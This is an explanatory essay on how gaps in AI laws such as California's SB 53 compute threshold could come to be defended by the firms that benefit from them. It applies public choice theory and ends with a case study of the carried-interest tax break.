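# How loopholes in AI regulation could become defended by their beneficiaries

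## What counts as a loophole, and the AI rules in question

AI laws apply only to the models, companies and uses that their drafters describe, and any description leaves something out. The gap can be worth money to firms that build or use what is left out, which gives them a reason to oppose closing it, even if nobody planned it.

One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, which places duties on companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Act counts a model as a "frontier model" only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including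 some that advanced the frontier. On a plain reading of the definition, some of the strongest models of 2026 are therefore not frontier models under California law. Anthropic need not publish the Act's transparency report when it releases one of them. If one causes a serious accident, the Act encourages but does not require the company to report it.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic arranged this. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms, and the company supported SB 53 while it was before the legislature. The reading also rests on the wording alone, since no court or agency has ruled on it, and Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest Claude models may well be over the threshold. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (the later stages of training) towards the total, but this does not seem to bring the other models back under the law. *backslashN's Shortform*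 (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes them.

A **loophole** is a gap between what a rule covers and what it was meant to cover, which someone can lawfully use. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and hides the fact is breaking the law, which is evasion, while a company that stops at 9 × 10^25 is not. A **rent** is the extra income or savings that a party gets from a rule or a gap in it. Anthropic's rent in the California case is the money it saves by not writing the reports, plus the legal exposure it avoids. This rent is probably small, since a developer can meet the Act's reporting duty with an ordinary model card (the technical description that developers often publish at release). A **constituency** is the set of people and firms who gain from a provision and can act together to keep it.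 So far the California gap has a beneficiary and a modest rent, but no visible constituency.

### Where gaps come from

Some gaps are drafting accidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are frontier-model laws that resemble California's. Both penalise any person who operates a "large frontier model" without first filing a disclosure statement, but neither defines that phrase. They define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" instead, and the mixed phrase looks like a mistake that Illinois copied from New York along with the rest of the clause. A court would probably interpret the clause as intended, and a gap this small is hardly worth defending.

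Other gaps are concessions that legislators made to pass the law. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis of the California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lists thirteen changes that narrowed the text "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered with an annual report of recommendations. The legislators knew that the higher threshold would spare a developer with revenue of $300 million from the heavier duties.

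Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended. The amendment, negotiated with the legislature, became law the following March and aligned the state with California, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It removed the earlier text's coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, and its exemption for training runs that cost less than $100 million, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The first deletion narrowed the law and the second widened it.

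A gap can also open after a rule is enacted, even if its text doesn't change. The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had reached it. State legislators then wrote it into law. Training methods improved while the threshold stayed the same, and capable models began to appear below it.

How a gap arose affects how soon the firms that benefit from it notice. Firms that bargained for an exemption know roughly what it is worth on the day the law passes, but firms that benefit from an accidental gap, or from a numerical threshold that technology has made outdated, may take years to realise they have something to lose.

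### Why the word is contested, and a test

People who want a stricter law tend to call any exemption a loophole, while people who want a lighter one tend to call the same exemption the law's proper scope. The $500 million threshold in SB 53 can be described either way. It is a concession to opponents in the committee's analysis, but the Act's findings present it as part of the design, because the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". There are also legitimate reasons for generous exemptions. The Center for Data Innovation calls covering models that pose nothing like catastrophic risk a "compliance tax" and says it blurs the line between exceptional systems and ordinary ones.

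A more neutral question is whether the gap defeats the rule's stated purpose. SB 53's findings, archived with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe a need to track the frontier of AI research and to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the Act's aim similarly, as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on.

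The compute threshold now partly fails to serve that purpose. The law was meant to produce evidence about the most advanced models, and it produces less when some of those models fall below the threshold. The legislature itself set a standard for the definition by telling the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier model" continues to refer to models at the frontier.

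Whether the revenue threshold is a loophole depends on the company. According to the findings, a small firm with a middling model should have light duties. The threshold becomes a loophole when a laboratory trains one of the best models in the world but escapes the heavier duties because it lives on investors' money and has almost no revenue.

The test is weak in one respect. It measures a law against its declared aim, and anyone who can bargain with legislators over the scope clause can also bargain over the purpose clause. In SB 53's findings, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and it leaves that problem to future legislation. Someone who believes the Act should have dealt with it already will find the test too forgiving, because a modest aim is easy to meet. The test is still better than arguing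 over labels, because both sides can check the answer against a text and some facts.

### Why lawmakers count computation

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text and alter those numbers, a little at a time, so that its predictions improve. Each alteration takes a great many additions and multiplications. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or **FLOP**, and the total over the whole of training is the model's training computation, or "compute". (The three American states count integer operations as well.)

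A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26. A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a fair figure for Nvidia's H100, would need some 8,000 years for that. About 32,000 of them could finish in 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour the bill would be around $140 million, so New York's original $100 million floor and its 10^26 line described roughly the same training run.

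Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy for it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also leaves most universities and start-ups outside the law without naming them. SB 53 includes some of this reasoning in its instructions for future updates, which require the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute count does fairly well on the first two criteria and passably on the third.

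The particular numbers have weaker support. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for them, and objects that newer "reasoning" models use much of their computation to answer questions, which a count of training operations leaves out. The American figure did single out a handful of systems for a while. Just after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it.

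### What the rules cover

Policy writers often present regulating AI technology and regulating its uses as rival approaches. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment, while advocates of model-based rules want developers to bear the regulatory burden so that users can adopt AI freely. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses both approaches.

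The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes this risk if a model was trained using more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

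The EU's training-compute threshold is one-tenth of California's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI do not depend on compute. The Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control, and also covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A small program that ranks job applicants can fall under these rules even when a far more powerful chatbot does not.

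The three American states' laws share one template and regulate only models. Each applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and general-purpose) with more than 10^26 operations. Each places more duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Smaller developers must publish a short transparency report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and must report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey regards mandated transparency of this kind as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster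 than detailed rules can.

New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Act (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

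| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Model able to perform a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; developer may rebut | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Listed use, or safety component of a regulated product | Risk management, data quality, human oversight |
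| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days |
| | and revenue above $500 million | Published framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois Act | Same two lines as California | Similar to New York; framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 |

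Davis Wright Tremaine describes the shared template as a de facto national standard, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state. Uniformity spares companies much duplicated work, but it also means that a model outside the definition in one state is outside it in all three. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, adopts the same definition.

New York and Illinois both require every frontier developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would have to report, yet would face no such penalty if it didn't. Neither text gives a reason for this difference. The legislators may have meant to be lenient with smaller firms, or they may have overlooked it.

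## Why people who gain from a gap organise to keep it

Suppose a New York legislator proposes that smaller frontier developers should face the same civil penalty as large ones when they fail to report a serious incident. A developer with $400 million in revenue then has to decide whether fighting the bill is worth the money. Since the 1960s, economists in the field of public choice have studied decisions like this by assuming that politicians, voters and firms all pursue their own interests. Their work explains fairly well why a privilege can last long after the reasons for it have gone. It is less useful for predicting which privileges will last, and one of its best-known arguments needs some revision.

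### Few winners and many losers

If a gap saves one firm $20 million a year and costs the public $30 million, spread evenly over 30 million people, each person loses a dollar a year. Nobody will study a bill to get a dollar back, and anyone who succeeded would recover it for everyone else too. The firm can employ a full-time lawyer to defend the gap and still keep most of the $20 million.

The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965. Olson (2008) explains in *Collective action* that members of a large group gain from a common effort whether or not they join it, and that no one member's effort can secure the result. Most therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Small groups can overcome this problem with selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. A trade association, for example, might share its legal advice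 only with firms that pay their dues. Often the largest member gains so much that it pays for most of the effort, and the smaller members benefit at its expense.

Elected officials have little reason to correct the imbalance. Callander, a political economist at Stanford, argues in the essay *Regulating AI* (2025) that politicians can safely ignore voters who have not heard of an issue or would not change their vote over it. A group with few votes can still get politicians' attention if it brings donations, organisation or a popular message.

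Even a small group of firms may fail to organise. Suppose three firms would each pay up to $4 million to keep a gap, and keeping it takes $9 million of lobbying. If each pays $3 million, they succeed and all three gain. But if two pay nothing, the third would have to spend more than the gap is worth to it, so it pays nothing either, and that outcome is also stable. The example follows an appendix to the working paper *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995), which the *American Economic Review* published in 1999. Theory alone does not determine which outcome the firms will reach, although an established trade association presumably makes joint lobbying more likely.

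### What a gap is worth to its holder

A saving that recurs every year has a value today. Capitalisation is the process by which that value enters the price of a firm or an asset. If a firm saves R a year indefinitely, and investors discount future money at a rate r, the saving is worth

V = R / r

With R at $20 million and r at 10%, V is $200 million. An investor who can earn 10% elsewhere would have to put in $200 million to get $20 million a year. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay about $200 million more for the firm with the gap open than with it closed. If a lobbying campaign would raise the gap's chance of survival by five percentage points, it is worth 0.05 × $200 million, or $10 million, to the firm, and the firm gains if it spends less than that.

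This assumes that a gap which survives the present bill lasts forever and saves the same amount each year. If legislators have a 10% chance of closing it in each later year, its value falls to R / (r + 0.10), or $100 million. If new technology will make the gap useless after five years, it is worth about $76 million, and the campaign is worth at most $3.8 million. If the saving instead grows by 5% a year, the gap is worth R / (r − 0.05), or $400 million. The saving from California's compute threshold could grow like this for a while, as better training methods allow more of the strongest models to be trained with less compute than the threshold.

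The five percentage points are the least reliable number in the example. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied all federal energy legislation in one two-year Congress and found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed. In *Lobbying for Power*, a set of slides on the same research, Kang reports an average shift of 0.05 percentage points, which was small partly because opposing lobbies cancelled each other out. At that rate the campaign would be worth only $100,000. Kang still estimated that lobbying returned more than 130% on average, because the sums at stake were so much larger than the sums spent.

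A study of the Waxman-Markey bill, a plan to cap American carbon emissions that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010, found a far larger effect. Lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. The researchers used a prediction market to estimate how much the bill would change each firm's value, and found that firms with more at stake spent more on lobbying, according to EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*, a page on one of the researchers. That is what the capitalisation argument predicts. But the 13-point drop is the combined effect of everyone who lobbied on one famous bill, so a lone firm defending an obscure exemption may have a much smaller effect.

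### The transitional gains trap

In 1975 Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice theory, used capitalisation to explain why some people fight hard for privileges that no longer seem to make them richer than their neighbours.

His example was the taxi medallion, a permit that a city requires for each cab and issues in limited numbers. Suppose the shortage of cabs lets each medallion holder earn an extra $20,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, the medallion will sell for $200,000. A driver who got one from the city at the start, for little or nothing, can sell it and keep the $200,000, which is the transitional gain. The driver who buys it earns $20,000 a year on her $200,000, no more than she could have earned by investing it elsewhere. Passengers still pay high fares, but the current holders are not getting rich from them. Yet if the city abolishes the system, the buyer loses $200,000.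 Many of the people who would lose did not lobby for the restriction, as Law & Liberty's *The Transitional Gains Trap* points out.

Other government benefits follow the same pattern as permits. When the American government required fuel companies to add ethanol to petrol, the price of corn land rose, so later buyers paid for the benefit of the mandate when they bought their fields (Econlib, *Gordon Tullock*). The tax deduction for mortgage interest also raised the price of houses. In November 2017 Republicans in Congress proposed to limit the deduction to the first $500,000 of a mortgage, and builders and homeowners objected at once. McKenzie (2017) argued that homeowners had a point because they had already paid for the future deductions when they bought their houses. The law Congress passed that December set the limit at $750,000 but kept the old limit of $1 million for existing mortgages.

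If a privilege costs the public more than it is worth to its holders, the public could in principle buy them out and still come out ahead. If a city's taxi medallions are worth $200 million to their owners and cost passengers $300 million, a payment of $250 million would leave both sides better off. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that such bargains fail because the holders do not believe they will be paid. Once they have given up the privilege, they have no way to make a later government pay.

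Tullock advised that "we should try to avoid getting into this kind of trap". AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023) compares this with a similar passage in *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith was a little more hopeful, and thought governments could remove tariffs if they did it "slowly, gradually, and after a very long warning".

The strict form of the trap fits AI rules only loosely. Nobody can sell the right to train below a compute threshold, so the value of a gap shows up, if anywhere, in the price of a whole company. Investors do seem to price political influence in general. When Congress tightened the rules on lobbying in 2007, the shares of firms that had lobbied more fell further, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. But a $200 million gap is only 0.02% of a $1 trillion company's value, and its shareholders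 would probably not notice the loss. A start-up whose investors paid for a business that depends on one exemption is in a position much more like the taxi driver's.

### Firms that build around a gap

Olson's argument is hard to apply to accidental gaps, because a firm strong enough to keep a favourable provision should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place. The provision would then exist whatever legislators had done earlier, and its history would explain nothing. For this reason Coate and Morris call the usual interest-group story "seriously incomplete". They argue that a firm values a policy more after living with it because it has invested in response to it.

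In the model, a firm works in one of two sectors, A or B, and pays s each time it moves between them. A government policy favours sector B. In an invented example, the firm earns $20 million in A. In B it earns $30 million with the policy and $5 million without it. Moving costs $6 million, and the policy costs the public $28 million when the firm is in B. The politician in charge cares about the country's total wealth but also likes contributions, and will give up $2 of public wealth for each $1 received.

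Before moving from sector A to sector B, the firm would pay at most 30 − 6 − 20 = $4 million for the policy. After moving, it would pay up to 30 + 6 − 20 = $16 million. The difference is twice the moving cost because a firm in sector A must still spend $6 million to benefit from the policy, while a firm in sector B has already spent it and would have to spend another $6 million to leave.

The politician's price is also lower once the firm has moved. If the firm is still in A, adopting the policy lowers total wealth by $24 million, so the politician wants $12 million. If the firm is already in B, dropping the policy would force it to pay for a move, so keeping the policy lowers total wealth by only $12 million and the politician wants $6 million.

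| $ million | Firm still in A | Firm already in B |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm would pay | 4 | 16 |
| Contribution the politician wants | 12 | 6 |
| Policy in force next period? | No | Yes |

Only the earlier policy differs between the two columns, yet the same firm and the same politician arrive at opposite results. A company that would never have paid for an exemption may therefore pay a lot to keep one that a drafting error gave it. The effect depends on how much the company has invested in relying on the exemption. If the moving cost were zero, the two columns would be identical. A developer that happens to train its models below California's threshold of 10^26 operations has invested nothing in the threshold and does not need it, but one that redesigned its training programme to stay below the line, and signed contracts on that basis, has a moving cost.

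Coate and Morris say their result needs three conditions. The politician must care about both public wealth and contributions, since one who cared only about public wealth would never keep the policy and one who cared only about contributions always would. Voters must not respond by choosing someone less open to lobbying. Most importantly, the citizens who pay for the policy must be unorganised, and Coate and Morris write that their theory "critically depends" on this. If citizens could bid against the firm, no policy that lowered total wealth would survive in the model.

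In Coate and Morris's model, a politician who foresees that a temporary measure will become permanent may refuse to adopt it, even when everyone would gain from having it briefly. A legislature could reasonably deny a young industry a two-year exemption for this reason alone. Coate and Morris also use the model to show how a lender such as the World Bank can permanently change a country's policy by making a loan conditional on a temporary reform, because firms adapt to the reform. By the same logic, an AI developer that has already paid for an audit department has less to gain from repeal of the rule that required it.

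### When the winners from a reform do not know who they are

People who would gain from closing a gap may stay passive because they do not know that they would gain, as well as because each has too little at stake. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows with a small example that a reform can fail a vote even when most voters would benefit and every voter knows that most would.

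Picture 100 workers, 40 of them in an industry that the reform will help and 60 in one that it will hurt. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2, in whatever units one likes. All 40 workers in the favoured industry win. So do 20 of the other 60, who will switch industries and do well. That makes 60 winners and 40 losers. But none of the 60 knows whether she will be among the lucky 20, and her expected result is

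(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.067

She votes no, as do the other 59, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40.

Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. But once it is in force, people find out how they have fared and can vote to repeal it, whereas if they reject a good reform, they never learn how they would have fared under it. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. They cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments liberalised trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy.

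*Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment by Ciccone, found that the bias does not follow even in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model. Workers who switch industries after a reform have already paid the cost of switching, so some who would have opposed the reform had they known how it would affect them end up defending it. Uncertainty can therefore produce a lasting reform that informed voters would have rejected. The mechanism is much the same as in Coate and Morris, and it fits the four trade cases at least as well.

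Firms that use an exemption in an AI rule can calculate what they would lose if the gap were closed. Some start-ups might gain by taking customers from an exempt rival, but no start-up can be sure that it would be one of them. Closing the gap would also protect people whom an accident would otherwise have harmed, but even afterwards those people can't tell that they were protected.

### The race between learning and lobbying

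Lawmakers would avoid most of these problems if they wrote the right rule before anyone had invested under the wrong one. Callander's essay argues that they cannot do this with a new technology, because they do not yet know what the right rule is. People learn what a technology does to society mainly by using it, but that use also makes the industry grow into an interest group, so by the time regulators have learned enough to write a good rule, they may no longer have the power to pass it.

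Callander traces a group's political power to its numbers (the votes within the industry and its suppliers), its message (how much sympathy the public has for it), its money, and its coverage (whether its voters live in places that decide elections). A rich industry can lack some of the others, but money alone can still bring it considerable power. The cryptocurrency industry, which had grown valuable very quickly, became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

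Companies that lead an industry early also gain political power early, and they can use it against competitors as well as regulators. Callander expects them to lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants may then copy that approach because it seems safer, and the industry may settle on it because it came first. On this account, firms may defend a badly drawn definition even when it covers them, if it falls more heavily on their rivals.

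The essay is an argument without data, and it treats the industry's power as something that mostly goes up. A serious accident would teach regulators about a harm and cost the industry public sympathy at the same moment, so in some cases the regulators could catch up quickly. The argument is stronger for harms that become apparent slowly. California's legislature chose to leave possible catastrophic risks from smaller developers to future legislation, which is sensible if a later legislature will be as free to act as the present one. Callander gives reasons to doubt that it will be. (His remedies aim mainly to keep market power from turning into political power.)

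### Does a buyer fight harder than the first owner?

A reader who signed as AlexR argued that capitalisation gives a person who bought a privilege the same incentive to defend it as a person who received it free, although Tullock's trap is often told as if the buyer will defend it more fiercely. The price the buyer paid is a sunk cost. If abolition would wipe $200,000 off the value of a medallion, the first owner and the second owner would each lose $200,000, and each should spend the same amount to prevent it. AlexR raised this objection with David Henderson, the economist who wrote Econlib's entry on Tullock, and Henderson (2018) replied in the same comment thread.

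Henderson accepted the logic but answered that most people do not think this way. Many treat a windfall as "house money", like a gambler's winnings, and mind less about losing it. Reformers also feel little guilt about taking a windfall from someone who was lucky, but more about taking an asset from someone who "paid for it fair and square". McKenzie relies on a related idea from psychology, the endowment effect, which is that people tend to value what they have above what they would pay to get it. AlexR disagreed, citing work by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler that attributes the effect to confusing experiments. Coate and Morris find such explanations plausible in some cases but hard to use, because it is difficult to say in general what people regard as the status quo.

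Henderson's remark about guilt is the most useful part of the exchange because it concerns the reformers. A legislator can abolish the first owner's windfall without guilt, but will hesitate to ruin a driver who put her savings into buying a medallion. The buyer may therefore keep her protection without fighting any harder than the first owner would have. If she borrowed to buy the medallion, abolition may also bankrupt her, whereas it would only have made the first owner less rich. She can still avoid that loss, so she has a rational reason to spend more on her defence.

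With these corrections, a weaker version of the trap argument still holds. A holder will spend no more to keep a privilege than its capitalised value, however she got it. Having paid for it mostly makes others more sympathetic to her. She will generally value a gap more than she did before it opened only if she has built something around it that she cannot easily move, as in Coate and Morris.

### Opponents, and politicians who collect

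Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, argued in 1983 that pressure groups defending a privilege compete with groups opposing it, and that this competition works against wasteful privileges. If two gaps were each worth $20 million a year to the firms using them, but one cost everybody else $21 million and the other $100 million, opponents of the second would have nearly five times as much reason to act. Its defenders would have no more reason to act than defenders of the first. Legislators would therefore be expected to close gaps sooner when they cost other people more.

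The evidence for this is mixed. Ando (2003), in *Do Interest Groups Compete?*, tested the idea on additions to the American list of endangered species. Groups pressed harder when they had more at stake, as Becker would expect, but they did not seem to react to pressure from opposing groups. Kang's finding that rival energy lobbies cancel each other out fits Becker's theory better. In the Waxman-Markey study, firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain, which suggests that groups defending an existing position have an advantage.

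Becker's mechanism also depends on opponents who can see how a privilege harms them. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, doubted that they usually can. He argued that voters would reject an open cash payment to a well-organised group, so such transfers need "concealment and confusion" to pass, and specialists invent complicated procedures to provide it. The public will struggle to see the harm from a definition buried in an AI statute, but a competitor who must meet duties that the definition spares someone else can see it more easily. Such competitors may be the organised opponents that Becker's mechanism requires.

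However, Tullock thought privileges could be removed. He observed that England had deliberately dismantled a highly developed system of them in the nineteenth century, and he thought few research topics were more important than how the reformers had won political support.

Tullock regarded the creation of transitional gains as a mistake, but Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, argues that politicians can make money from it. Holcombe builds on earlier work by the economist Fred McChesney, who described how politicians can threaten a firm's income and collect payment for leaving it alone. A privilege that a legislature could abolish at any time lends itself to such threats, because its holders have a large asset at risk and will contribute to campaigns year after year to protect it.

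This could make a gap more or less durable. Legislators who profit from a gap have a reason not to close it, but the money they take comes out of the rent, which McKenzie notes can weaken the holders' defence of the gap. If contributions absorb $5 million of the $20 million a year in the earlier example, the gap is worth $150 million to the firm instead of $200 million, and raising its chance of survival by five percentage points is worth $7.5 million instead of $10 million. Holcombe's argument is a reason for caution about bills that would close a gap but never reach a vote, because some of their sponsors may prefer threatening to close the gap to actually closing it.

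### Six questions to ask of any gap

Based on these arguments, there are six questions to answer about a gap before predicting whether it will last. A very strong answer to one question can outweigh several weak ones, so the answers do not add up to a score.

1. How large is the rent? The yearly saving, discounted over the time that the gap is likely to stay useful, limits what its holders will rationally spend. A firm that saves $50,000 by skipping a report will not hire a lobbyist over it, though it may sign a letter that someone else has written.

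2. How concentrated is it? The amount at stake for each holder matters more than the number of holders. Carried interest, a tax rule that favours the managers of investment funds, gives large sums to a fairly small group. Millions of people benefit from the mortgage-interest deduction, but each homeowner can lose thousands of dollars, and builders with much more to lose will organise on their behalf.

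3. How much investment depends on it? A firm that could comply tomorrow at little cost will give up more easily than one that has designed products, contracts or data centres around the gap. This answer changes with time, so a gap that nobody would have defended in its first year may have determined defenders by its fifth.

4. How visible is it? Opponents cannot organise against a cost that they have not noticed. Publicity can also alert firms that had not realised they were benefiting, but they would usually have found out anyway when someone tried to close the gap.

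5. How sympathetic are its holders? Legislators find it easier to take a windfall from a giant company than to take an asset from a small firm that paid for it or relied on the law in good faith. Large firms know this, and have good reason to put small ones at the front of a campaign.

6. Must someone act to close it? If a gap stays open until a legislature passes a new law, its defenders need to win at only one of many stages, such as a committee vote or a governor's veto. If it closes on a set date unless legislators renew it, the defenders have to assemble a majority themselves.

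## Carried interest and tax shelters

American fund managers have kept a reduced tax rate on much of their pay despite almost twenty years of attempts to end it, including attempts by three presidents. Other tax breaks with rich and well-advised users did not last. In 1986 Congress ended the loss-making partnerships that doctors and dentists bought to cut the tax on their salaries. After 2000 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shut down more aggressive shelters that accounting firms sold to millionaires. All of these breaks had organised defenders, so organisation alone cannot explain why only one survived.

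### How carried interest works

A private equity fund buys companies to resell them at a profit. Most such funds are partnerships between the managers and outside investors such as pension funds. *Taxation of Carried Interest* (Marples, 2022), a report for Congress, describes the usual contract, known as "2 and 20". The managers receive a yearly fee of 2% of the invested assets, plus 20% of the profits once the fund has earned an agreed minimum return. The 20% share is called carried interest, or carry. Managers often invest their own money too, but it made up only about 3% of what private equity firms raised in 2005.

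Suppose outside investors put $100 million into a fund, which buys a company and sells it five years later for $150 million. Leaving aside fees and the minimum return, $40 million of the profit goes to the investors and $10 million to the managers. The fund is a partnership, so it pays no income tax. It passes the profit on to its partners, and the profit keeps its tax classification. The fund made a capital gain, so the managers' $10 million also counts as a capital gain, although they put up none of the $100 million.

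On $10 million of carry, the top long-term capital gains rate of 20% makes the tax $2 million. If the law treated the money as pay, the top rate would be 37% and the tax $3.7 million, so the managers save $1.7 million. The latest Senate bill, the Senate Finance Committee's *Ending the Carried Interest Loophole Act*, gives the rates as 23.8% and 40.8% because it includes a further 3.8% tax in each. Marples thinks fund managers are probably exempt from the extra tax on investment income, which would make the difference about 21 points, or $2.1 million.

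Managers also gain by paying tax later. When the fund starts, they receive the right to a share of its future profits. That right is already worth something, but they pay no tax on it until the fund sells its assets.

According to Marples, the tax treatment of carried interest results from the way several parts of the tax code interact, including the rules on partnerships, capital gains and property given in return for services. Congress never set out to write a tax break for fund managers. Fortune's *Trump looks to end a controversial tax loophole* (2025) reports the industry's point that the treatment is more than 70 years old. Mother Jones (2022) instead traces it to 1993, when the IRS changed its rules in the industry's favour. It adds that the change mattered little before the 2003 tax cut because the rates on ordinary income and capital gains were roughly even in the 1990s. That is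 mistaken, because the top rates from 1993 were 39.6% on ordinary income and 28% on capital gains, and Congress cut the capital gains rate to 20% in 1997. The bigger change in the following years was the industry's growth, from $5 billion under management in 1980 to more than $1 trillion in the 2000s.

### Attempts to close it

Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, heard about "2 and 20" in early 2007 from an old classmate, a tax lawyer whose clients used it. That June he introduced a bill to tax carry as ordinary income, the same day the private equity firm Blackstone went public. The House passed versions of the bill four times, according to Mother Jones. The Senate came closest to passing the change in June 2010, when 57 senators supported a package that included it, three short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

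The private equity industry organised at about the time it came under threat. Carried interest had by then had beneficiaries for decades, but hardly any visible constituency. IVCA's *Highlights of Private Equity Policy Lunch* (2025) reports that the event's moderator, Lee Mitchell, recalled private equity having been "a sitting duck" in Washington, with nobody there to defend it. Its trade group, now called the American Investment Council, has operated since April 2007, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying. Private equity and investment firms spent about $3.6 million on lobbyists in 2006 and $75 million over the next four years, by Mother Jones's count.

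During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to end the carried interest tax break. His adviser Gary Cohn later said that the White House had "probably tried 25 times" to get the change into the 2017 tax law. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, a former hedge fund manager, brokered a compromise instead. A fund must now hold an asset for more than three years, rather than one, before the managers' share of the gain qualifies for the 20% rate. Marples calls the effect uncertain, because funds customarily hold their investments for five to seven years. The new rule hurt hedge funds more, since many trade quickly. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, told Mother Jones that most hedge fund managers now pay ordinary rates.

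The compromise also gave the industry a new argument. When House Republicans left carried interest alone in 2025, the American Investment Council said that "the President's 2017 law struck the right balance" (Beltran, 2025, *GOP bill cuts social spending*). Before 2017, critics could describe the tax break as an oversight by Congress, but Congress has since legislated on it and chosen to keep most of it.

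Democrats tried again in 2021 and 2022. Kyrsten Sinema, a Democratic senator from Arizona, refused any change to carried interest in the Build Back Better bill, so Democrats removed the provision. In summer 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act originally contained a milder measure that extended the holding period to five years and tightened how funds measure it. Sinema objected to that as well, and the party could not pass the bill without her vote. Tax Notes (2022) reported that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, replaced the measure with a tax on companies that buy back their own shares. Anyone who mainly wanted to pay for the bill had little reason to object, because the new tax would raise $73 billion, about five times the official estimate at the time for taxing all carry as ordinary income.

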